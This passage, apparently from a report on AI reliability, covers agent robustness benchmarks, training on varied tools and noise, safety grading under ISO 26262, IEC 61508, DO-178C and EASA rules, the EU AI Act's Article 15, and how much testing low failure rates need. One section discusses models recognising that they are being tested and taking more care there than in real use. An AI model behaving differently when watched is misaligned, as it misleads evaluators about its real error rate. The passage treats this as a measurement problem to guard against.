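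Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the final answer. Asking an agent afterwards how confident it is may not help much. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each τ-bench task, and most models' ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

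Success rates also leave out some of the cost. Hunyuan-3-High's mean use of tokens, the units of text providers charge for, was 73% higher on the altered tasks it solved. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. A company that budgets for the typical task could therefore underestimate its total bill.

### Why a renamed field does less harm than a false description

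These results seem to contradict each other, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents handle altered tools well. They probably differ because of what the agent can still find out. If the database renames "flight_number" to "flightNumber", the number is still there and the new name is easy to read. If a tool times out, the agent gets an error message and knows to try again or use something else. But if a tool that opens all types of file is described as opening only some, the agent doesn't use it where it should, and no error appears because the tool still runs.

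Some of Xu and colleagues' results support this explanation. They made 67 changes to tools for Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a description lowered the model's success rate by 21.1 percentage points (a net loss of four successes in 19 tests), while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points (one in 19) and adding a fake one lowered it by 4.3 points (one in 23). But these samples are small, the results all come from one model, and the tasks differed between groups.

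Tests on science problems gave similar results. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) broke 620 problems into sequences of 3 to 13 dependent steps and introduced 13 kinds of flaw, such as a false premise, conflicting evidence or a misleading hint about method. The eight models often kept going after their information had gone wrong. An error could stay hidden for several steps, until a later calculation used the faulty value. Once it had spread beyond the step where it first appeared, it was much more likely to persist than to be corrected.

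A test of the warehouse agent should therefore include errors that produce no warning. Disconnecting the stock database is an easy and useful test, but an agent that handles a lost connection correctly may still act on outdated data if the database returns yesterday's stock figures.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

The tests described so far use long tasks that give an agent many chances to go wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that have different names, a different order or a rearranged picture. Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools.

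The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A question that a model gets right five times out of six therefore counts for only 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the four values gives the score for the group. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

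Some of the drop occurs because a model must be right 16 times instead of once. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors fall mostly on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

Those questions are hard to find because a model that fails one usually answers very similar questions correctly every time. Each of the 12 best models made errors on only one question in 61% to 85% of the groups where it made any, and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together got only 11 wrong answers. A developer who tested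 only one of those three questions would have concluded that the models could do this kind of task.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra reasoning did little to help. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its group score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle that the question had deliberately changed. Image classifiers learn similar shortcuts, though here the misleading cue is a well-known puzzle.

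These rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The results also don't show that people would be more consistent. People working with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time on their first attempt at the original questions, which is below the best models, and nobody asked them to repeat the exercise.

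### Does greater capability bring robustness?

A model that never made a mistake would also be consistent and robust. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep moving on to harder ones. Until models stop making mistakes, the question is how closely consistency and robustness rise with accuracy.

*CAVEAT* (2026) contains some of the best evidence that robustness rises with capability. In its shopping test, the environment steers agents away from the best purchase for their users. With low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored at the bottom of the scale, while GPT-5.5 made the best purchase 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%. With high effort, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90.0%. The models still did worse than on the same choices without steering. Steering is also closer to manipulation than to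 natural change, so a model that resists it won't necessarily notice an outdated refund rule.

Newer models did better on the easy questions too. The group score rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rabanser and colleagues had found slower improvement in the models they tested, the latest of which came out in May 2026. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but the combined reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

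In the table of ten models, the three with the highest capability index lost, on average, less than half as much as the other seven. But the rank correlation between capability and robustness, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. With ten models, it would have to be about 0.65 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the results are consistent with a moderate link or none.

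The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the capability index, but on APEX-Agents DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% of its score while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 4.4%. Luck may have contributed to Flash's score on the unaltered tasks, which was the highest of any model, but Flash would still have lost 44% if it had started from Pro's score of 84.0. On Toolathlon, the two models lost almost the same share. Flash therefore seems to have a weakness that shows up in the professional tasks but not in the software tasks.

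Lyu and colleagues also report that models with higher accuracy on unflawed science problems sometimes lost more accuracy when the problems contained flaws. As with image classifiers, ordinary scores aren't enough to choose between two good models. The warehouse should start with a capable model and test it on its own refund requests and tools, especially if the agent will issue refunds without a person checking them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable as they become more autonomous.

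### Training agents on varied tools

Rather than wait for better models, developers can train agents under varied conditions, as robot makers do with domain randomisation. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) shows how badly some agents need such training. AgentLM-7B, a small model trained partly on records of agents at work, shopped on a simulated website using two actions, "search" and "click". When the researchers renamed these "find" and "press", its average score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. The familiar names had always worked in training, so nothing had discouraged the agent from relying on them.

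Their remedy starts by replacing every tool's name with a neutral label, such as "function_01", so that the agent has to read the descriptions. They then make a second version of each training task, with new labels, the tools in a different order and an inferior copy of every tool. As well as rewarding correct calls, they penalise the agent for choosing differently in the two versions:

penalty = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a))

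Here q(a) is the probability that the agent picks tool a in the first version, p(a) is the probability that it picks the equivalent tool in the second, and the sum runs over all the tools. Suppose there are two tools and the agent picks the right one 90% of the time in the first version but 60% in the second. The penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the probabilities are the same in both versions, the penalty is zero.

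Tajdini and colleagues tested the result on 13 kinds of change that hadn't appeared in training, such as typing errors and the addition of a cheaper tool that does the same job. The table shows the percentage of correct calls for two small models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: original tools | Qwen2.5-3B: new changes | Qwen3.5-4B: original tools | Qwen3.5-4B: new changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
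| Neutral labels and varied tools | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| The same, with the penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

The training carried over to unfamiliar changes, though the penalty contributed little of the gain. For the smaller model, neutral labels alone raised the standard version's score on unfamiliar changes from 40.6% to 49.5%. Training on varied tools added another 4.7 points, and the penalty added 1.9. The newer Qwen3.5-4B had less room to improve, and neutral labels without the matching training made it perform worse.

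The results were less encouraging on longer customer-service tasks. The specially trained Qwen3.5-4B's score fell the least when conditions changed, but the standard version scored higher both before and after the change. A smaller drop is little use to customers if the agent solves fewer of their problems. The experiments also cover only models of up to 9 billion parameters, with one training run per setting, so nobody knows yet how much the largest models would gain.

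Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, also kept the test changes out of training. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one to imitate recorded solutions and the other with rewards for correct answers. Both had near-perfect scores in the familiar environment but did worse when the tools, requests or results changed. The imitating agent relied too much on familiar tool names. The rewarded agent had a better grasp of what the tools did, but was poor at recognising tasks it couldn't complete. Lv and colleagues trace this to the reward, which came from finished answers and so did little to teach the agent to stop.

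### Training agents on noise

Developers can also train agents to handle vague users and unreliable tools. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with users who were ambiguous, contradicted themselves or rambled, and with tools that failed or returned truncated, misleading or padded results. They kept at least half of the practice runs free of this noise. When an agent's success rate with one kind of noise came within 5 percentage points of its rate without noise, they made that kind harder and more frequent.

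The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model completed food-delivery tasks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean runs only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every run | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Clean and noisy runs, with rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Training on a mix of clean and noisy runs worked best on both tests. Adding noise to every run worked worse than adding none, even on the noisy test, probably because the agent succeeded too rarely to learn which of its actions were good.

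It is unclear whether this training helps with unfamiliar kinds of trouble. The noisy test also consists of difficult users and unreliable tools, and several of the same researchers helped build it. Chen and colleagues didn't leave one kind of noise out of training and then test the agent on it, whereas Tajdini and colleagues did this with changes to tools. Robustness to one change doesn't always bring robustness to another, as with the robot arms that improved under new camera angles but still failed from new starting positions.

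### Models that recognise a test

All these results apply to real work only if a model behaves there as it does in a test. A language model may be able to tell that it is being tested, because simulated customers can sound artificial and faults may occur more often than in a real office. If it can tell, it might take more care than usual, which would make its score too high.

To make their changes hard to spot, Xu and colleagues told the model that wrote them to match the style of the original and never to use words such as "fake", "benchmark" or "trap". In the 30 failures they read, the agent never wrote that it suspected anyone had altered its input. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have had suspicions it didn't write down. The researchers also looked only at failures, so they would have missed any run in which the agent recognised the test, double-checked everything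 and passed.

The warehouse can check for this once its agent is at work. If the agent mishandles 2% of vague refund requests in the test, but staff who review a random sample of real ones find errors in 8%, the test underestimated the error rate. The agent may have recognised that it was being tested, or the simulated customers may have been clearer than the real ones. Either way, the manager should rely on the 8% figure.

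## How do safety rules grade systems by the harm they could do?

The warehouse manager might accept an agent that mishandles 8% of vague refund requests, but not a robot that fails to notice 8% of the workers crouching in its path. Engineers in aviation, car making and other dangerous industries account for this difference by giving each function a safety level, which reflects how much harm its failure could do. The higher the level, the more evidence developers must produce before anyone may use the system.

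Safety rules grade a system before there is anything to test. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, describes the usual order of work. Engineers first look for hazards and estimate how likely and how bad each one is. They then choose safeguards and write safety requirements. After that, they design the system, test it against those requirements and monitor it in use.

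Training, by contrast, mostly rewards a model for good average performance. As the National Academies point out, it therefore tends to accept errors on rare cases in exchange for accuracy on common ones. If a crouching worker appears in one picture in 100,000, a model that misses every one of them loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. Because the ordinary accuracy score weights every picture equally, someone has to decide separately that those pictures matter more.

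### How a car function gets its grade

Car makers use ISO 26262, a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. Its grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A, the lowest, to D. In his survey of such standards, Lohn describes how engineers rate each hazard on three scales.

| Scale | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Severity: how badly could people get hurt? | S1 light or moderate injuries; S2 severe injuries, survival probable; S3 life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain |
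| Exposure: how often is the car in a situation where this failure would be dangerous? | E1 very low probability; E2 low; E3 medium; E4 high |
| Controllability: could the driver or someone else still prevent the harm? | C1 simply; C2 normally; C3 with difficulty or not at all |

Exposure is easy to misread. It doesn't measure how often the part fails. For windscreen wipers, it measures how often it rains.

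The standard has a table for all 36 combinations, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10, which only one combination reaches, means ASIL D, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Half of the combinations total less than 7. These get no ASIL, and the manufacturer's ordinary quality controls are enough.

A function that slows a car for a queue on the motorway might fail to recognise the queue. A crash at motorway speed could kill someone, so severity is S3. Drivers meet slowing traffic on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. Controllability depends on who is watching the road.

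| Who can step in | Controllability | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver with a foot near the brake | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| A driver who is only half watching | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| Nobody | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

The software is identical in all three rows. Guidance in the standard reserves C1 for situations where at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, and C2 for those where at least 90% could. A manufacturer that claims C1 is therefore making a claim about drivers and ought to test it with them, including some who have been on the motorway for two hours with nothing to do. EASA (2026) makes the same point about pilots and controllers, warning aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Remote staff are also a doubtful basis for a good rating. Waymo's could help one car at a dark junction but not hundreds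 at once, so a rating that is fair for one car may be too generous for a fleet.

In Lohn's list of typical grades, airbags that go off for no reason and some steering failures get a D, a failed rear-view camera gets a B, and losing the rear lights on both sides gets an A. He expected many functions to move toward D as automation took over from drivers.

A company can also lower a grade by restricting where it uses a system, without changing the software. Suppose a driverless car may fail to see lane edges in snow, a hazard with severity S3 and controllability C3. In a city with a little snow each winter (E2), the hazard is ASIL B. If the company runs its cars only where snow hardly ever falls (E1), it is ASIL A. Lohn mentions this kind of restriction as a legitimate way to reduce exposure, which it is if something actually keeps the cars off the road when it does snow.

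The ratings are still judgements. If two teams differ by one step on every scale, one team can grade a hazard D and the other A. A reader who sees only the letter can't tell whether the engineers assumed a careful driver or a distracted one.

### The failure rates behind the grades

Many industries use IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. IEC 61508 is a general standard that defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and assigns a range of failure rates to each.

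| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | Failures per use, for functions needed only rarely |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The per-use column is for things like an emergency shutdown that a plant needs less than once a year. Lohn's table of per-use rates gives only the upper end of each level's range.

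Aviation's levels run in the opposite direction from the car industry's, with A the strictest. To assign a level, engineers begin with the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft.

| Design assurance level (DAL) | Worst effect of failure | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

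For cars, the approximate figures are 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for both ASIL B and C. Lohn puts ASIL A at about 10⁻⁶.

Even at these low rates, a large fleet can expect failures. At the ASIL D rate of one failure in 100 million hours, a machine that never stops would fail about once in 11,400 years. A fleet of 200,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, covers 73 million hours a year, so it would have a failure about every 16 months at that rate and about seven a year at the rate for B and C.

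### A failure rate or a way of working?

Many safety engineers object to treating the grades as failure rates for software. Lohn quotes two standards on this. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, states that the probability of failure of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, states that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

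The objection rests on a difference in how hardware and software fail. Brake hoses wear out more or less at random, so an engineer can test 10,000 of them, count the ones that burst and estimate a failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, but any mistake in it is in every copy, and each copy fails whenever it receives the input that triggers the mistake. The failure rate is therefore how often that input occurs, which depends on where people use the software. Even ISO 26262's hourly targets cover random hardware failures but not mistakes in code.

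DO-178C therefore grades the development work rather than the result. Developers must meet 71 objectives for level A software, 26 for level D and none for level E. Testing is also stricter at higher levels. For example, a rule might brake a car if something is ahead, the car is moving and the driver isn't already braking. At level C, testers must run every line of code at least once. At level B, they must also test the rule both when it brakes the car and when it doesn't. At level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four tests.

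This way of grading is much less useful for a neural network. A network's code is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single test picture will run nearly all of it. The network's behavior depends on millions of learned numbers, which a reviewer can't check line by line. According to the National Academies, mathematical proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of change and don't scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

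Lohn accepts that treating the levels as failure rates is "a disservice to the standards and to safety culture", but argues that AI designers still need to know the order of magnitude they are aiming for. The best image classifiers of 2020 got more than one picture in a hundred wrong. That error rate puts them in the lowest SIL when failures are counted per use, and they do far worse when failures are counted per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the classifier would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to stay under one error in a thousand hours, the most lenient rate in aviation.

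That calculation is too harsh because it counts every wrong picture as a failure of the whole system. A robot that misses a worker in one picture gets another look a tenth of a second later. Suppose it does harm only if it gets five pictures in a row wrong. With a 1% error rate, if errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. With 36,000 chances an hour, the robot would fail about once in 280,000 hours, which is good enough for SIL 1. But the errors won't be independent. A model that can't recognise a crouching worker will probably miss the same worker in all five pictures, just as the language models that failed an easy question tended to fail it every time.

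So the same 1% error rate is compatible with anything from 360 failures an hour to one in 280,000 hours, a range of eight orders of magnitude. A designer can't calculate the system's failure rate from the classifier's error rate without knowing whether the errors come in runs. Lohn is still right that designers need a rough target and that a 1% error rate should alarm anyone building a critical system.

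A failure rate also holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. The warehouse robot's score dropped when soft bags became common, although the robot hadn't changed. Anyone who reports a failure rate for a learned system should also report the operating domain and how often each condition occurs there. Without that information, the objection in DO-178C applies even more strongly to learned systems than to ordinary code.

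*MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), a notice from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, warns that AI may bring safety risks that are hard to quantify. It adds that nobody can yet prescribe a general solution, other than designing the surrounding system to contain those risks.

Another idea is to license an AI system as an operator, much like a driver, who passes an exam, practises under supervision and can lose the licence later. Lohn considers this promising but not a near-term solution, because existing exams are designed for humans. He adds that copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same day, unlike human drivers, who differ from one another, but that an examiner can test one model in far more depth than anyone could test millions of drivers. EASA also mentions licensing as a longer-term possibility.

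### Aviation's rules for learned systems

EASA has gone further than most regulators in adapting the old grades to machine learning. Its concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, keeps the existing assurance levels and adds many objectives for learned systems. The objectives include testing for robustness and designing the system to detect when its inputs leave the specified range.

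For each objective, the level determines whether EASA expects the applicant to meet it and have that confirmed independently, expects the applicant only to meet it, or leaves it to the applicant's discretion.

The objectives also depend on how much authority the system has. In Level 1 applications, people carry out every action, with help from the AI. In Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees and can override it. EASA stresses that this scale is largely separate from criticality. A tool that only gives advice can still be safety-critical, for example if a pilot has three seconds to act on the advice and no other way to check it.

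For now, EASA will also accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in aircraft parts below level B. That excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. In conventional designs, developers can sometimes lower an item's level when another item backs it up, but they can't do this for items inside the learned part.

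The ceiling exists because, according to EASA, there is still no accepted way to show compliance with several demanding objectives at the highest levels. One objective requires a quantified limit on how much worse a model could do on new data than on the data it learned from. Such limits exist in theory, but for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. EASA says it will revisit the ceiling after gaining experience. Refusing level A seems the right response to the dispute over rates, as long as neither a measured rate nor a record of careful work can yet support a level A claim.

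In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into detailed specifications, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The agency explains in Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal keeps an initial limit on how critical a system can be and forbids systems from learning in service. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled, documented change.

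The ban is there because a model that adjusts itself after every flight soon differs from the one that was tested. But it also prevents the system from adapting as soon as it meets something new. The National Academies argue that any system working in an open environment will meet new kinds of object even inside its operating domain, and that its developers need a continuous process for collecting data on them and retraining. That process can run between flights, so it is compatible with the ban, but only if the updates come quickly enough. Slow approval would leave aircraft flying with weaknesses their makers had already fixed.

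The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems whose decisions nobody can trace are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that the AI label does not justify less control. EASA agrees that AI must not lower safety expectations, but it emphasizes proportionate requirements. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if a person fully and independently checks that output.

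The work is unfinished. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to Halldale, that proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to existing aviation law. The proposal was not on the list of recent work that EASA gave the aviation authorities in September 2026. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation in which the human may not be present.

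### Cars, factories and clinics

In the car industry, ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a learned system can cause a crash without one. A pedestrian detector may run exactly as built and still miss someone walking out of low sun. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI in road vehicles. It adds no new scale, so engineers still assign an ASIL to the hazard, then use the document to help work out what safety requirements and evidence the learned part needs. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can later turn into a full standard or withdraw.

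For other industries, ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It grades AI systems by how directly they affect safety and how well existing methods suit the technology. In the easiest class, developers can follow existing safety standards. In the middle class they can't, but other methods can compensate. In the hardest class, no known set of methods is enough. The ISO/IEC 22440 drafts are an attempt to build requirements on that guidance. Technical reports don't set requirements, so the developer and whoever approves the product still largely choose the evidence.

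Medical regulators also grade devices by risk, but they rely more on trials with patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three classes, from I (lowest risk) to III (highest). In 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading them. The FDA placed the software in class II, with special controls that include clinical testing.

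The company's trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of the patients it should have referred and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. Missing 12.8% of cases would be too many even for SIL 1 on the per-use scale. The comparison is a little unfair, because the disease usually develops slowly and a negative result comes with an instruction to return in a year, so the clinic has a second chance to catch a missed case, which is not possible when a braking system fails. In the car industry's terms, the failure is severe but fairly controllable.

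The authorisation was also limited to a single model of camera, which made the operating domain small enough for one trial to cover. This restriction was sensible, because ten near-identical retina models in D'Amour and colleagues' study behaved differently from one another on an unfamiliar camera.

### What Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act defines risk much as safety engineers do, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Tamponi and colleagues describe its four categories, which range from minimal to unacceptable risk. The main technical requirements all apply to one category, high-risk systems, rather than increasing from one category to the next as they would with safety levels. A program that ranks job applicants and one that keeps a lift from moving with its doors open could both be high-risk, and Article 15 would set the same requirements for both.

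The law's own text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to:

- have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life
- come with instructions that state their accuracy and how the provider measured it
- be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings
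- avoid, as far as possible, feeding their own biased outputs back into later decisions, if they go on learning after sale
- withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance

Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a provider can achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans, so the Act's "robustness" includes much of what engineers call resilience. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, likewise interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requirements for resilience against disruptions to performance.

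Neither "appropriate" nor "as resilient as possible" defines how much a provider must do. Taken literally, the second phrase sets no limit, because engineers can always add another backup. The article contains no benchmarks or measurement methods, though the European Commission must encourage their development. It also requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy but not their robustness. Article 13, which covers instructions, partly fills that gap by requiring providers to state the robustness they tested for and any known circumstances that could reduce it.

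These rules don't apply yet. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the dates less than a month before. It cites the late preparation of technical standards as one of the reasons. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, there are now two dates:

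- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules

The European Commission originally wanted to tie the requirements' start dates to the standards. Legislators dropped that link, so the requirements will apply even if the standards aren't ready, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

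Cars and aircraft come under the Act only indirectly. Their own safety laws will eventually include requirements that match the Act's, which is one reason for EASA's 2025 proposal. Machinery is moving to a similar arrangement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the new law, says the high-risk requirements will move into the EU's machinery rules, with a target date of 2 August 2028. The warehouse robot would probably be subject to them through those rules.

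The amending law also narrows the meaning of a safety component. Under the new explanation, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This includes the robot's model for detecting workers but not the one that tells cartons from soft bags, which is there for efficiency. The distinction matches the engineers' practice of grading each function separately. However, it leaves out a risk, because the parcel model may cause an injury if it mistakes a worker for a carton.

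### General or specific standards

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and systems that conform to them count as meeting the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline records the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, including robustness, were still in development.

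Tamponi and colleagues doubt that future general standards will give providers much guidance on testing robustness. When they wrote, Europe had adopted only one international document on robustness. It covers only neural networks and gives an overview of assessment methods without specifying which perturbations to test or how much loss of performance is acceptable. A planned extension should include tests and metrics, but they think a single document is unlikely to cover every use. Providers left to choose for themselves may pick whatever is convenient and comply only superficially.

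Tamponi and colleagues also find official expectations contradictory. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors but are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, which they consider hardly feasible. They find the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies more practical, because it calls for at least a range of technical options and guidance on how to apply them.

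There is still a good case for general standards. They take less effort to write and maintain, as Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge, and they give regulators and companies a shared vocabulary. They should also stay useful for longer. A list of recommended benchmarks can be obsolete within months, while a rule that testers must set the tolerable loss before the test will make sense for decades. General standards could also spare a company that sells the same vision model to hospitals, farms and car makers from proving the same basic facts under three unrelated schemes.

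Safety engineering has long combined general and industry-specific standards. The National Academies describe a base of "horizontal" standards such as IEC 61508, with "vertical" standards for individual industries on top. ISO 26262, for example, adapts IEC 61508 for the car industry. Tamponi and colleagues propose much the same structure for AI, with general principles and, for each sector, a catalogue of the perturbations that matter there. They also propose a public repository of recommended tests, to which providers could contribute methods and experience between official updates.

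The European Union's amending law says that the Commission should request standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and older safety laws, and that these should build on the general AI standards. A standard for medical scanners could list the scanner changes that every classifier must be tested on, which a general standard can't do. The list would also stop manufacturers from testing only under conditions their products handle well.

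Sector-specific standards are difficult to write because each sector needs its own experts and its own agreement on what counts as a tolerable loss. The bodies that would have to organise this work have already missed two deadlines for the general standards.

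## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare enough?

A standard that lists every scanner or lamp to test must also state how many times to test each one. Suppose the warehouse robot must miss a crouching worker less than once in a thousand encounters, and it detects a crouching dummy 100 times in a row. A robot that misses one dummy in 50 would also detect all 100 about 13% of the time, so this result can't rule out a miss rate twenty times the limit.

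### Counting clean trials

If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a system that bad to have little chance of passing. They choose a confidence C, often 95%, and require

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest n that will do:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, it takes about 3/p trials with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

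| Claim | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 1,000 uses | 2,995 |
| Less than one in a million uses | About 3 million |
| Less than one in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years on one unit |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies such limits to AI agents and traces them to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934. The 95% means that a system worse than p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. People still misread it as a 95% chance that this system is better than p, but that chance also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the system was better than p.

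Good systems can fail this test too. A robot that fails once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as the first row allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To pass 19 times out of 20, it would have to fail only about once in 58,000 trials. To pass more good systems, testers can allow one failure and run about 4,740 trials instead, but they have to decide this before they start. A team that adds trials after every failure until the results look good will approve too many bad systems.

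*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a legitimate way to stop testing early, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. The tester repeatedly compares how well the results fit an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, and stops as soon as one fits much better. The main benefit is being able to stop early, rather than a lower minimum mileage, because settings that reduce the minimum also make the test reject acceptable systems fairly often.

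### Why testing can't reach one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered an aircraft system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. A single unit running non-stop at that rate would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail. Testing ten thousand units at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 1993 that very low failure probabilities take too many trials to demonstrate.

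Developers can try to predict a program's final failure rate from how quickly it improves as they fix faults, but rarer faults take longer to find. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program from an earlier experiment, which failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted trend suggested that 23 repairs would make the program good enough for flight control, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

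Systems that make few decisions are easier to test. Flight control software handles at least ten inputs a second, but if a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. A computer can run an image classifier on thousands of pictures a second, but the testers need a different picture for each test, and someone has to know the right answer for each.

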